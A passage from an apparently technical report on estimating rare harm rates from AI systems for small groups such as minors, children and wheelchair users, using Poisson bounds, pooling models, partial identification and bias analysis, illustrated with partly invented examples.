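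Copying the method of Yoldas and colleagues would leave the same gap. An auditor could add "I am 14" to half the prompts to find out whether the chatbot treats people who give that age differently, but the test would miss any harm that arises because 14-year-olds ask about different things or talk for longer.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, account for the variety of prompts by starting from a specified distribution of inputs. They estimate how often a model's most likely next word is a particular target, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Even with a known distribution and very small models, the methods they compared made errors. Some searched for an input that triggers the target, often found none, and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another tended to overestimate. An auditor who used one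 of the search methods on a small group's prompts could mistake a failed search for proof that the system is safe.

Nobody outside the company can specify the distribution of prompts that teenagers in distress send. Angell and colleagues used some of their prompts to predict the worst risks among the rest, and the predictions were accurate, but all the prompts came from the same set of rewordings. Adults' prompts would not support a forecast for teenagers in the same way. The researchers suggest building a model of what users ordinarily ask and using it to estimate harm. An analyst comparing two groups would need a separate model for each.

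## Small counts and pooling across groups

An auditor who finds too few harmful replies can sample thousands more, but nobody can do that with injuries. An analyst who has counted one injured child, or none, must work out which harm rates that count rules out. If it rules out very little, the analyst can borrow information from other groups, but doing so may hide that one group is in more danger than the others.

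### What a few events can show

If harms occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* harms is e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!. After *k* harms are observed, the exact 95% interval for *m* runs from the value at which *k* or more harms would occur 2.5% of the time to the value at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

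| Events counted | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 30.9 |
| 100 | 81 | 122 |

Dividing the limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Waymo's cars had one crash with a pedestrian in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.11 per million miles, which includes the human rate of 0.084. If Waymo's cars hit pedestrians as often as human drivers do, they would have about 4.2 crashes on average over that distance, but there would still be an 8% chance of one or none.

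The exact interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.006 to 1.3. The published interval, 0.03 to 1.69, matches an approximation that works poorly when there is only one event. Both intervals include 1.

Seven events are much more informative, if the comparison figure is right. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected under Waymo's benchmark, which gives an interval of 0.03 to 0.16 for the ratio of observed to expected crashes. The human crash rate from Teoh and colleagues lowers the expected number to about 23, and the interval becomes 0.12 to 0.63. Changing the benchmark therefore shifts the estimated ratio by more than chance plausibly could.

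The Poisson distribution suits exposure measured in miles or hours. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, recommends the binomial distribution when the exposure is a number of people, each of whom can suffer the harm only once. The two distributions give almost the same answer for rare harms.

### When nothing has happened

A count of zero gives only an upper limit. When *m* events are expected, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when *m* is 3.0. By the *rule of three*, an analyst who sees no events in *n* units of exposure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. The table's limit for zero is 3.7 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. For rare events,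 it replaces the 3 with about 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but *n* is then the size of the subgroup. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial has liver failure, the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. If only 60 of those patients were over 80, the upper limit on the risk for people over 80 is 1 in 20.

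Drug regulation shows the risk of using an upper limit as an estimate. Regulators' guidance applies the rule of three, which gives an upper limit, to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. The stated frequency can then be higher than the real one simply because the trials were small.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients and the length of follow-up. To allow for unreported harms, the guide for drug safety staff suggests repeating calculations with the count multiplied by up to ten. A count of zero stays zero when multiplied, so the analyst has to reduce the exposure instead. If only one harm in ten is recorded, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*.

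### How many miles for children

The same arithmetic gives the distance a fleet must drive to show that it injures fewer child pedestrians than human drivers do. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. Assume that children would be the victims in 10% of them, or 0.034 per million miles. The fleet then needs 3 ÷ 0.034, or about 87 million miles, without injuring a single child. Each injury raises the requirement:

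| Crashes that injure a child | Upper limit on *m* (one-sided, 95%) | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 87 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 138 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 184 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 226 million |
| 4 | 9.2 | 267 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 307 million |

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles. On these assumptions, the evidence would favour them if up to four of the seven pedestrian injury crashes involved children, but not if five did. If children's share were 5% instead of 10%, every distance in the table would double. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, the cars would need to drive about 355 million miles for the evidence to favour them, even if they had no such crashes involving children.

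Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its cars injured children half as often as human drivers do, the fleet would have only a 22% chance of driving 87 million miles without injuring a child.

The distances are far longer for wheelchair users. If wheelchair users made up 0.5% of the pedestrians that human drivers injure, a fleet would need to drive about 1.75 billion miles without injuring one.

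### Borrowing information from other groups

Survey statisticians have a similar shortage of data when a national survey reaches only a few people in each town. In *small-area estimation*, they use a model and outside information to steady estimates that Dagdoug and Haziza describe as too unstable on their own. One widely used version is the *Fay–Herriot model*, a three-step method that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places.

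1. Calculate the *direct estimate* from the group's own data, along with its sampling variance, which measures how much it would vary by chance.
2. Fit a regression to all the groups and use it to predict this group's value from its traits.
3. Take a weighted average of the two, with this weight on the direct estimate:

weight = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + sampling variance)

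The between-group variance measures how far the groups' true values lie from the model's predictions.

In an invented example, a pedestrian detector misses 12 of 30 wheelchair users. The direct estimate of the miss rate is 40%, with a sampling variance of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30, or 0.008. A regression on height and posture predicts 25%. The between-group variance is 0.0025, so true miss rates typically differ from the predictions by about 5 percentage points. The direct estimate gets a weight of 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.008), or 24%, and the prediction gets the rest, so the combined estimate is 29%. This pull from 40% towards 25% is called *shrinkage*. If the detector had missed 1,200 of 3,000 wheelchair users, the direct estimate would get a weight of 97% and the combined estimate would be 39.5%.

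Nobody observes the between-group variance, so the analyst has to estimate it. One way is to average the squared gaps between the direct estimates and the predictions, then subtract the average sampling variance. If the squared gaps average 0.0105 and the sampling variances average 0.008, the estimated between-group variance is 0.0025. If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero, and each group's final estimate equals its prediction.

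Estimates of between-group variance are unreliable when there are few groups. Waymo's published rates imply about 183 injury crashes across five areas, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. A standard calculation that uses the overall rate as the prediction for every area puts the between-area standard deviation at 0.09 per million miles. Atlanta had seven crashes in 8.6 million miles, or 0.81 per million. With that standard deviation, Atlanta's own data would get a weight of 9%, and its estimated rate would fall to 0.69. A spread at least as wide as the one observed would appear about 18% of the time if all five areas had the same true rate, so the true between-area variance could be zero. It could also be several times larger than the estimate.

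### Pooling counts of rare harms

For counts, analysts often use the *gamma–Poisson model*. A gamma distribution describes how harm rates vary across groups and serves as the *prior*, which is what the analyst believes about a group's rate before seeing that group's data. Two numbers define the prior: the average rate and the amount of exposure that would carry as much weight as the prior.

Suppose delivery robots injure people at an average of 1 per million encounters across many groups, and the prior is worth 2 million encounters. It then counts as if the analyst had already seen two injuries in 2 million encounters. Wheelchair users had three injuries in 0.5 million encounters, a direct estimate of 6 per million. All these numbers are invented. The pooled estimate adds the injuries and the encounters:

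pooled rate = (2 + 3) ÷ (2 million + 0.5 million) = 2 per million

The weight on the group's own data is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20%. The exact interval for the direct estimate is 1.2 to 17.5 per million. The pooled 95% interval is much narrower, at 0.65 to 4.1 per million, but it is correct only if the prior is correct.

The prior counts as much as a number of encounters equal to the average rate divided by the between-group variance. If the average rate is 1 per million and the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.71 per million, the variance is about 0.5, and the prior counts as much as 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 million encounters. If the groups differed more, the prior would count for less and each group's own data would count for more.

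The Fay–Herriot formula would give a very different answer for the same counts if the sampling variance were carelessly calculated from the group's own rate. That variance is 6 ÷ 0.5, or 12, so the weight on the group's rate drops to 0.5 ÷ 12.5, or 4%, and the pooled estimate drops to 1.2. A group with no injuries would have an estimated sampling variance of zero, so its rate of zero would not be shrunk at all. This method therefore shrinks alarming rates heavily and reassuring ones little or not at all. The gamma–Poisson model avoids this problem because its weight depends only on exposure.

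### How well pooling works for AI evaluations

Researchers have tested these methods on evaluations of AI models by treating the results from a large dataset as the truth and checking how well each method recovers them from a small sample. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimates four language models' accuracy on narrow topics using *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from the groups themselves. The paper's method uses the same weighted average as Fay–Herriot but allows any regression model, not just a linear one.

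Across the multiple-choice datasets, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with direct estimates and 20% lower than with regression predictions alone. A 30% reduction is roughly what an evaluator would gain by collecting 43% more questions on every topic, but it would still leave the estimate for a group with three observations unreliable.

The weighting matters most when the regression is poor. In a test with 50 questions per topic, the regression alone typically had 52% more error than the direct estimate, while the weighted average had 14% less. On one set of text-generation tasks, however, pooling produced 60% more error than the direct estimates.

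Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, studied medical AI that gives each patient a risk score. They modelled how the scores depend on patients' traits and true outcomes, then calculated each group's error rates from the fitted model. They tested this on samples of 5,000 patients from a diabetes dataset of 96,229 hospital admissions, and the estimates improved most for the smallest groups.

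Simulations by Miller and colleagues also show how pooling can fail. When risk scores depended on combinations of traits, such as race together with age, a model that treated each trait separately had much larger errors than the direct estimates. They recommend testing the model on patients it was not fitted to, and using direct estimates for any group where it does badly. That check is weakest for the smallest groups, which have the fewest patients to test on.

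*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same diabetes data and divides patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. In a sample of 5,000, eight groups had fewer than ten patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The regression includes effects for each trait and a separate effect for every group, with a penalty that shrinks effects the data don't support. With enough data, the model can therefore represent any pattern of differences between groups.

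This approach was much more accurate than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Simpler shrinkage methods did about as well. Herlihy and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than those from direct estimates. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still but missed the true value too often.

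Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between the groups in how often the system missed patients who were later readmitted. They conclude that the samples were too small to tell whether the groups differed, and they warn against reading the result as proof of equal performance.

Newer work often replaces the regression with more flexible machine-learning models. Dagdoug and Haziza warn that a flexible model fitted to the same sample used to compute the estimates can distort both the estimates and their intervals. One remedy, which Fogliato and colleagues used, is *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst splits the data, fits the model on one part and applies it to the other.

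No method can make up for having almost no data. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, studied a model that helped a US health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a specialist hospital. They wanted to know how often the model gave a low risk score to patients who would die or return to hospital if they were not transferred. They rewrote each group's miss rate so that it draws on everyone's data:

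group's miss rate = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed patients ÷ group's share of patients at risk)

The fraction has the same form as the *c*/*p* that Dai and colleagues used for complaints. The method greatly reduced the uncertainty for Black patients, although the model had missed only 11 of them. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5% of 3,649 patients, or about 55 people. The older method estimated their miss rate at 100% and gave no interval. The new method gave a more believable estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%.

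### The group that pooling hides

The main objection to pooling is that it works against the people the analysis is meant to protect. Pooling improves average accuracy across groups by pulling the estimates for unusual groups towards the rest, and a group in real danger is unusual. Fogliato and colleagues accept this objection and say that someone who cares about only some of the groups should not try to minimise the average error.

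Suppose the true rate for wheelchair users in the robot example is 6 per million. Over many repeats of the same year, the direct estimate would average 6 and the pooled estimate would average 2. The typical error (the root mean squared error) would be 3.5 per million for the direct estimate and 4.1 for the pooled one. The pooled estimate has the smaller typical error when the true rate is between about 0.2 and 4.8 per million. Under the prior, fewer than one group in 1,000 has a rate above 4.8.

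The pooled interval does even worse, and would contain a true rate of 6 in only about 3% of repeats. Fogliato and colleagues' intervals are built differently, but they too are guaranteed 95% coverage only on average across groups. If 99 groups have coverage of 96% and the hundredth has 3%, the average is still 95%.

Pooling also makes groups harder to compare. The direct estimate for wheelchair users is six times the average rate, but the pooled estimate is only twice the average. Herlihy and colleagues found a similar effect in tests of five commercial speech recognition systems. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and pooling moved both towards the middle. The rates moved further when they counted the 105 speakers instead of the 4,282 recordings. Counting speakers is sounder because recordings of one person are not independent. Miller and colleagues add that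 pooled estimates are correlated, so the uncertainty of a gap between two groups is hard to calculate.

Analysts who don't pool often leave small groups out or merge them, which can be worse than pooling. Merging is itself a form of pooling, one that gives no weight to what makes each group different. In earlier work on the COVID-19 model, Wastvedt and colleagues put Asian, American Indian and other patients into a single "all other races" category, which they now consider of little use.

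One way to reduce the masking is to include group traits in the model, so that it pulls each group's estimate towards those of similar groups instead of the average for all groups. Suppose other groups with limited mobility average 4 injuries per million encounters. With a prior mean of 4, still worth 2 million encounters, the pooled estimate for wheelchair users is (8 + 3) ÷ 2.5, or 4.4 per million. This is the best remedy when similar groups exist, but it doesn't help a group whose danger is unique, for example because the robots' sensors are mounted too high to detect someone seated.

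Another option is to use a *heavy-tailed prior*, which allows for a few groups with extreme rates. Suppose 95% of groups follow the original prior and the other 5% follow a much wider one, an exponential distribution with an average of 5 per million. Three injuries in 0.5 million encounters are about five times as likely under the wider prior, so the probability that wheelchair users follow it rises from 5% to 21%. The pooled estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.8 per million. This improvement is modest, but it grows with more data. After 12 injuries in 2 million encounters, the original prior gives 3.5 and the heavy-tailed one gives 5.1.

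The analyst can also report the probability that the group's rate exceeds some threshold, instead of relying on a single estimate. For a threshold of 3 per million:

| Prior | Pooled estimate | Probability that the rate is above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, mean of 1 | 2.0 | 13% |
| Heavy-tailed | 2.8 | 28% |
| Mean of 4, from similar groups | 4.4 | 86% |

Although the pooled estimate for wheelchair users is only 2, there is a 13% chance that they face at least three times the average danger. A regulator could investigate any group for which this probability is at least 10%. With the original prior and 0.5 million encounters, it takes three injuries to reach that threshold. The next table compares this rule with investigating whenever the direct or the pooled estimate is above 3.

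| Rule | Injuries needed | Chance of flagging a group with a true rate of 6 | Chance of flagging a group with a true rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate above 3 | 2 | 80% | 9% |
| Pooled estimate above 3 | 6 | 8% | about 0.001% |
| At least a 10% chance that the rate is above 3 | 3 | 58% | 1.4% |

The pooled estimate almost never flags the group in danger. The direct estimate usually does, but if two of 200 groups were in danger, it would also flag about 18 safe ones. The probability rule would flag about three safe groups and detect each group in danger slightly more than half the time.

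These rules differ only in how many injuries trigger an investigation, because all the groups in the example have the same exposure. A regulator could get the same results without a model by choosing a cut-off of three injuries. The model is useful when exposures differ, because it can set a suitable cut-off for each group.

The probabilities in the first of these tables range from 13% to 86% for the same three injuries, depending on the prior, so an analyst who wants a particular answer can pick a prior that gives it. Choosing the prior before seeing the group's count prevents this. It also helps to publish the direct and pooled estimates together, each with its interval. A reader who sees 6 injuries per million encounters (1.2 to 17.5) next to 2 (0.65 to 4.1) can tell that the lower figure comes mostly from other groups. With 0.5 million encounters, an analyst can't determine whether wheelchair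 users are in unusual danger, whichever model they choose.

### When the exposure is itself an estimate

The gamma–Poisson weight treats the exposure as an exact count. Outsiders usually have only an estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Here is what that would do to wheelchair users and to a much larger group that had 300 injuries in an estimated 50 million encounters:

| True exposure | Wheelchair users, direct | Wheelchair users, pooled | Larger group, direct | Larger group, pooled |
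|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 12 | 2.2 | 12 | 11.2 |
| As estimated | 6 | 2.0 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Twice the estimate | 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 3.0 |

The pooled rate for wheelchair users looks robust only because the model gives their data so little weight. Pooling does not protect the estimate for the larger group, whose own data get a weight of 96%. That weight is so high because the chance error on 300 injuries is only about 6%, and the formula leaves out the exposure error, which is many times larger.

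The analyst can correct this by giving the exposure a distribution. A computer draws an exposure from that distribution, calculates the pooled distribution of the rate, draws a rate from it, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the drawn rates reflects both exposure error and sampling error. In the Fay–Herriot model, the analyst can add the variance from exposure error to the sampling variance, which gives less weight to groups whose exposure is poorly known.

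Exposure errors also distort the prior. Suppose every group has the same true rate of 1 per million, but the exposure estimates are off by about 30% in random directions. The direct rates will then scatter by roughly 0.3 per million, even if the analyst counts many injuries. That scatter will inflate the model's estimate of how much the true rates differ between groups, so the model will shrink the estimates too little.

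Errors that all the small groups share are harder to notice. If people who tick the wrong box inflate a survey's count of one rare group, they will probably inflate its count of every rare group. Harm rates calculated directly from these counts will then all be too low by a similar factor, and so will a model's predictions for rare groups. The direct and pooled estimates will therefore agree closely even though both are wrong.

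## Stating a result when exposure stays uncertain

An analyst who can't correct an error in the exposure figures can still work out how much the error could change the result. The simplest way is to choose the lowest and highest believable values for each unknown, calculate the rate ratio at the extremes and report the whole range. Economists call this *partial identification*, because the data limit the possible answers without determining a single one.

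### Bounds from missing data

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, used the method on a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they could find only 64 of them, and 21 of those had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share of men with a home was 21/106, or 20%. If all 42 did, it was 63/106, or 59%. The width of this range equals the share of men who went missing. Interviewers found 14 of the 31 women again, and three of those had a home, so the range for women is 10% to 65%.

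The bounds don't show that men were more likely than women to find a home, since the women's range contains the whole of the men's. That conclusion comes from the usual shortcut of assuming that the missing people resemble those the interviewers found, which gives 33% for men and 21% for women.

Bounds also work when the missing number is a denominator. On 6 April 2020, Italy's COVID-19 deaths equaled 12.5% of its confirmed infections, but most infected people had probably never been tested. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated bounds on the true number of infections in Italy and two US states. New York had tested 1.7% of its population, and 41% of the tests were positive. Without assumptions about the untested 98.3%, almost any infection rate was possible.

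They added the assumptions that untested people were no more likely to have caught the virus than tested people, because doctors mostly tested those with symptoms, and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Under these assumptions, New York's infection rate was between 0.8% and 64.5%. In Italy, between 0.1% and 8.6% of infections ended in death. Even that wide range excludes the 12.5% that a reader would calculate from the official counts.

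Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges that fewer people will believe. Manski (2003) calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) demonstrates it with a US election poll from summer 2024, in which pollsters reached 1,532 voters, about 1.4% of those they tried to call.

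| Assumption about voters who didn't respond | Support for Trump | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as those who responded | 54.4% | ±2.5 |
| Nothing known | 50.1% | ±49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% support him | 50.1% | ±19.7 |
| Support is up to 10 points lower than among those who responded | 49.5% | ±5.1 |

The first margin covers only chance. The others combine chance with the largest bias the assumption allows, and polling more people in the same way would barely reduce them.

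### A chatbot and its users under 18

The invented database used earlier has 100 recorded harms, 12 of them to one group. In this example, that group is a chatbot's users under 18, and exposure is measured in conversations. The company's age estimates suggest that minors have 4% of conversations, and a survey of teenagers suggests 10%, so the analyst takes those as the limits for *p*. Harms to minors could be reported more or less often than harms to other users, because teenagers may hide a bad conversation but parents who find one may be quick to complain. The analyst therefore allows relative reporting, *b*, to range from 0.5 to 1.5.

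The rate ratio is lowest when *p* and *b* are both at their highest, and highest when both are at their lowest:

lowest ratio = (12/88) ÷ (10/90) ÷ 1.5 = 0.8

highest ratio = (12/88) ÷ (4/96) ÷ 0.5 = 6.5

Minors could therefore suffer harm slightly less often than adults, or more than six times as often.

An analyst who varied one unknown at a time would have missed the first possibility. The ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.3 with *b* fixed at 1, and from 1.2 to 3.6 with *p* fixed at 7%. Both ranges lie above 1, so the analyst would conclude that minors are in more danger whatever the values of *p* and *b*.

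Varying one bias at a time is common in epidemiology too. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated studies of breastfeeding and asthma in which the true risk ratio was 0.51. With no correction, the typical estimate was about 0.73. Correcting one bias at a time left it between 0.71 and 0.76, apart from one correction that gave a wildly inaccurate estimate. Correcting all the biases together gave 0.50. The researchers knew the right size of every bias only because they had built the simulation. When they analysed data from real children, the two approaches gave similar answers.

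The range of 0.8 to 6.5 doesn't yet allow for chance. The standard error of the logarithm of 12/88 is √(1/12 + 1/88), or 0.31, which gives a factor of 1.83 in each direction. Dividing the lower end by this factor and multiplying the upper end by it widens the range to between 0.45 and 12.

That interval is designed to contain the whole range of possible ratios 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that readers usually care only whether it contains the true ratio. When the range is wide, the true ratio can't be near both ends, so the analyst needs to allow for error at only one end and can use 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. This narrows the interval slightly, to between 0.49 and 11. When the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, using 1.645 makes the interval too short, and Imbens and Manski give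 a correction.

### Tipping points

An analyst may be unable to defend any particular limits, such as an upper limit of 1.5 for *b*. A *tipping-point analysis* doesn't require them. It starts from the conclusion and calculates how large an unknown would have to be to overturn it. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes this as the bounds calculation run backwards.

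In the chatbot case, the ratio equals 1 when *b* is (12/88) ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The interval for chance already reaches 1 when *b* is that value divided by 1.83.

| Minors' share of conversations | *b* at which the ratio falls to 1 | *b* at which the interval first includes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 6% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 8% | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.67 |

If minors have 6% of conversations, a harm to a minor would have to be 2.1 times as likely to reach the record as a harm to an adult before the apparent extra danger disappeared. A reader who finds that far-fetched can accept that the best estimate is above 1 without agreeing on a value for *b*. The third column is a stricter test, which analysts are more tempted to leave out. A simulated treatment study in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* shows the same gap between the two tests. The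 treatment's benefit vanished if patients who didn't reply were 7.2 points worse off than predicted, but it lost statistical significance at about 4.7 points.

The table varies two unknowns together. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two trials in which researchers did the same for missing data. With four or five unknowns, there are too many combinations to print.

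### Drawing the unknowns at random

With bounds, an analyst cannot treat a *b* of 0.9 as more believable than a *b* of 0.5. *Probabilistic bias analysis* lets the analyst give some values more weight than others. A computer draws *p* and *b* from distributions the analyst chose, adds random error to account for chance, calculates the rate ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst reports the median result and the range that holds the central 95%, called a simulation interval.

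For the chatbot, suppose the analyst gives *b* and the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, with 95% of the draws inside the limits used before. The median ratio is 2.3, the simulation interval runs from 0.9 to 6.0, and 96% of the simulated ratios are above 1.

The 96% depends heavily on the analyst's choices. These distributions put the middle value of *b* at 0.87, which assumes that harms to minors probably go unrecorded more often. Multiplying every value of *b* by 1.5 lowers the share of draws above 1 to 81%. The calculation also treats errors in *p* and *b* as unrelated, but heavy use in schools could raise both minors' share of conversations and the chance that an adult notices and reports a harm. A correlation of 0.5 between *p* and *b* widens the interval to 0.8–6.8.

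Analysts can't correct these choices from the records. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that the size of a bias has to come from outside the data being analysed, usually from a validation study. Where no such study exists, analysts can ask experts, though the experts can all be wrong in the same direction. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, each expert marks a range that they think has a two-in-three chance of containing the true size of a bias.

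Wu, Mertens and colleagues (*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, 2020) ran this kind of analysis on nearly the same problem as Manski and Molinari. They assigned probability distributions to the accuracy of the tests and to the chance that people with and without serious symptoms got tested, then drew from them 10,000 times. They estimated that the US had 6.5 million infections by 18 April 2020, with an interval of 2.2 million to 14.9 million, compared with 721,245 confirmed cases.

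The top of that interval is about seven times the bottom, compared with about 80 times for Manski and Molinari's New York range. Both teams worked from counts of tests and positive results, so most of the extra precision came from assumptions. When Wu and colleagues assumed more infection among untested people with mild or no symptoms, their estimates rose.

Bounds suit a dispute in which both sides, such as a company and a regulator, might accept the limits but would never agree on which values inside them are likely. A tipping point is better when nobody can defend a limit for one of the unknowns. Probabilistic analysis is worth doing when validation studies support the distributions, or when a decision needs a probability. *Quantitative bias analysis in practice* adds that probabilistic analysis is easier to present when there are more than two unknowns. In the chatbot case, *b* can only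 be guessed, so the bounds should come first and the simulation second.

Any of the three can mislead if the analyst leaves out a bias. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* revisits a study that linked coffee to cancer. The link held under a range of assumptions about how the researchers had selected participants, but later studies never reproduced it, and other biases may have caused it.

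### Which study to fund next

Suppose a better survey narrows minors' share of conversations to between 5% and 6%. The rate ratio then lies between 1.4 and 5.2, which excludes 1. Sampling error widens this range to about 0.8 to 9.5, which includes 1.

| Source of uncertainty | Highest ratio ÷ lowest ratio, before survey | After survey |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' share of conversations (*p*) | 2.7 | 1.2 |
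| Relative reporting (*b*) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chance | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Before the survey, *p* and *b* contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Now reporting contributes much more, and another usage survey would waste money, because the interval would still run from 0.85 to 8.6 even if the survey established that the share was exactly 5.5%.

A study that narrowed *b* to between 0.8 and 1.2 would reduce the uncertainty far more. The ratio would lie between 1.8 and 3.2, or between 0.97 and 5.9 with sampling error, which would then be the main source of uncertainty. Researchers can't control how many harms occur, but if the database grew to 200 records with the same proportion of minors, the interval would become 1.2 to 5.0.

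Researchers could estimate *b* from the overlap between the database and an independent source, such as clinic records, as with the two lists of wheelchair users' deaths. If the database contains about half of the clinics' cases, they would need roughly 190 cases in each group to estimate *b* that precisely. If it contains a tenth of them, they would need about 1,700, and collecting that many may cost more than the answer is worth.

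The source also has to match the population in question. If the clinics are all in one country and the chatbot's users are not, the analyst needs to allow for a difference between the two populations. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* does this for air pollution by treating the local value and the regional average as separate quantities, so evidence about one provides only limited information about the other.

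### Combining methods whose biases differ

Another approach is to study the question with several methods that would go wrong for different reasons. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, call this *triangulation*. It differs from a meta-analysis, which pools similar studies to reduce the error due to chance but does not remove a bias they all share.

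Suppose a city wants to know whether robotaxis handle children worse than adults, and has three pieces of evidence:

| Method | What could mislead it |
|---|---|
| Crash-only ratio: children per adult among pedestrians hit by robotaxis, divided by the same figure for human drivers | Robotaxis meet a different mix of pedestrians; different reporting of their collisions with children |
| Survey-based rate: recorded hits on children and adults, divided by estimated encounters | The survey misses children's trips; different reporting of collisions with children |
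| Audit of the detection software | Test images unlike real streets; a missed detection may not lead to a collision |

The crash-only ratio and the survey-based rate are not independent evidence, because both rely on the same crash reports and a bias in those reports can make them agree. Suppose the cars are no worse with children, but press interest makes a robotaxi's collision with a child twice as likely to be recorded as its collision with an adult. If human drivers' collisions have no such imbalance, both methods will give a ratio of about 2.

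Because the audit uses no crash reports or exposure figures, publicity can't explain its result. If it also finds that the software detects children less reliably, the case for a real problem becomes much stronger. If it finds no difference, the city should examine reporting closely before it blames the cars, though the cars could still react badly to children they have detected.

The city shouldn't average the three numbers, because they measure different things. The crash-only ratio compares robotaxis with human drivers, the survey-based ratio compares children with adults, and the audit counts missed detections. A crash-only ratio of 1 and a survey-based ratio of 2 could both be right if human drivers also hit children twice as often per encounter as they hit adults.

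When methods estimate the same quantity, an analyst can calculate how much their agreement reduces uncertainty. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 from chance and 0.3 from bias, on the logarithmic scale. A single estimate is then uncertain by a factor of 2.0 in each direction. Averaging ten estimates reduces that factor to 1.25 if their biases are unrelated, but only to 1.8 if they all share one bias.

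Biases are most useful when they push in opposite directions. Suppose complaints can only understate minors' relative rate of harm and give a ratio of 1.6, while another method can only overstate it and gives 3. The true ratio then lies between 1.6 and 3, apart from sampling error. If complaints gave 3 and the other method gave 1.6, and chance couldn't explain the difference, at least one assumption about the direction of bias would be wrong. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes choosing complementary methods in advance. Doing so also makes it harder to drop whichever method gives an unwelcome result.

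Wu and colleagues' estimate that about 2% of the US population had been infected allows a rough check of this kind with real data. At least four groups had meanwhile tested blood for antibodies, and their results ranged from 0.4% of people in Seattle to 4.4% in Baton Rouge. The two approaches have different sources of error, since Wu and colleagues relied on guesses about who got tested, while the blood surveys, like any survey of a rare group, are prone to false positives.

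The blood surveys covered only a handful of cities, so they can't confirm a national figure, and Wu and colleagues warn that at least two of them used unreliable tests. But the surveys didn't rely on the guesses about testing, so they are stronger evidence for a rate of a few per cent than another model built on those guesses would be.

### Acting before the answer is in

After the better survey, the interval for the chatbot runs from 0.8 to 9.5, which includes both a ratio of 1 (no difference) and a ninefold difference. A company could point out that there may be no difference, but somebody still has to decide what to do while the uncertainty remains.

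The case for precaution is strongest when the people at risk can't protect themselves. A 13-year-old may not recognise manipulation, and a child crossing the street never agreed to share it with robotaxis. Precaution also makes sense because some of the harms are permanent, whereas a company can remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary. The company usually holds the data that would narrow the range, so a regulator who waits for the range to exclude 1 before acting gives the company a reason not to examine that data.

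However, a wide range mostly reflects how little is known. A group with the same number of recorded harms and the same uncertainty as minors had before the survey, but a central estimate of 1, would have an interval from about 0.2 to 5.2. A regulator who acted whenever the upper end passed 3 would impose restrictions on behalf of nearly every poorly studied group, including many in no special danger.

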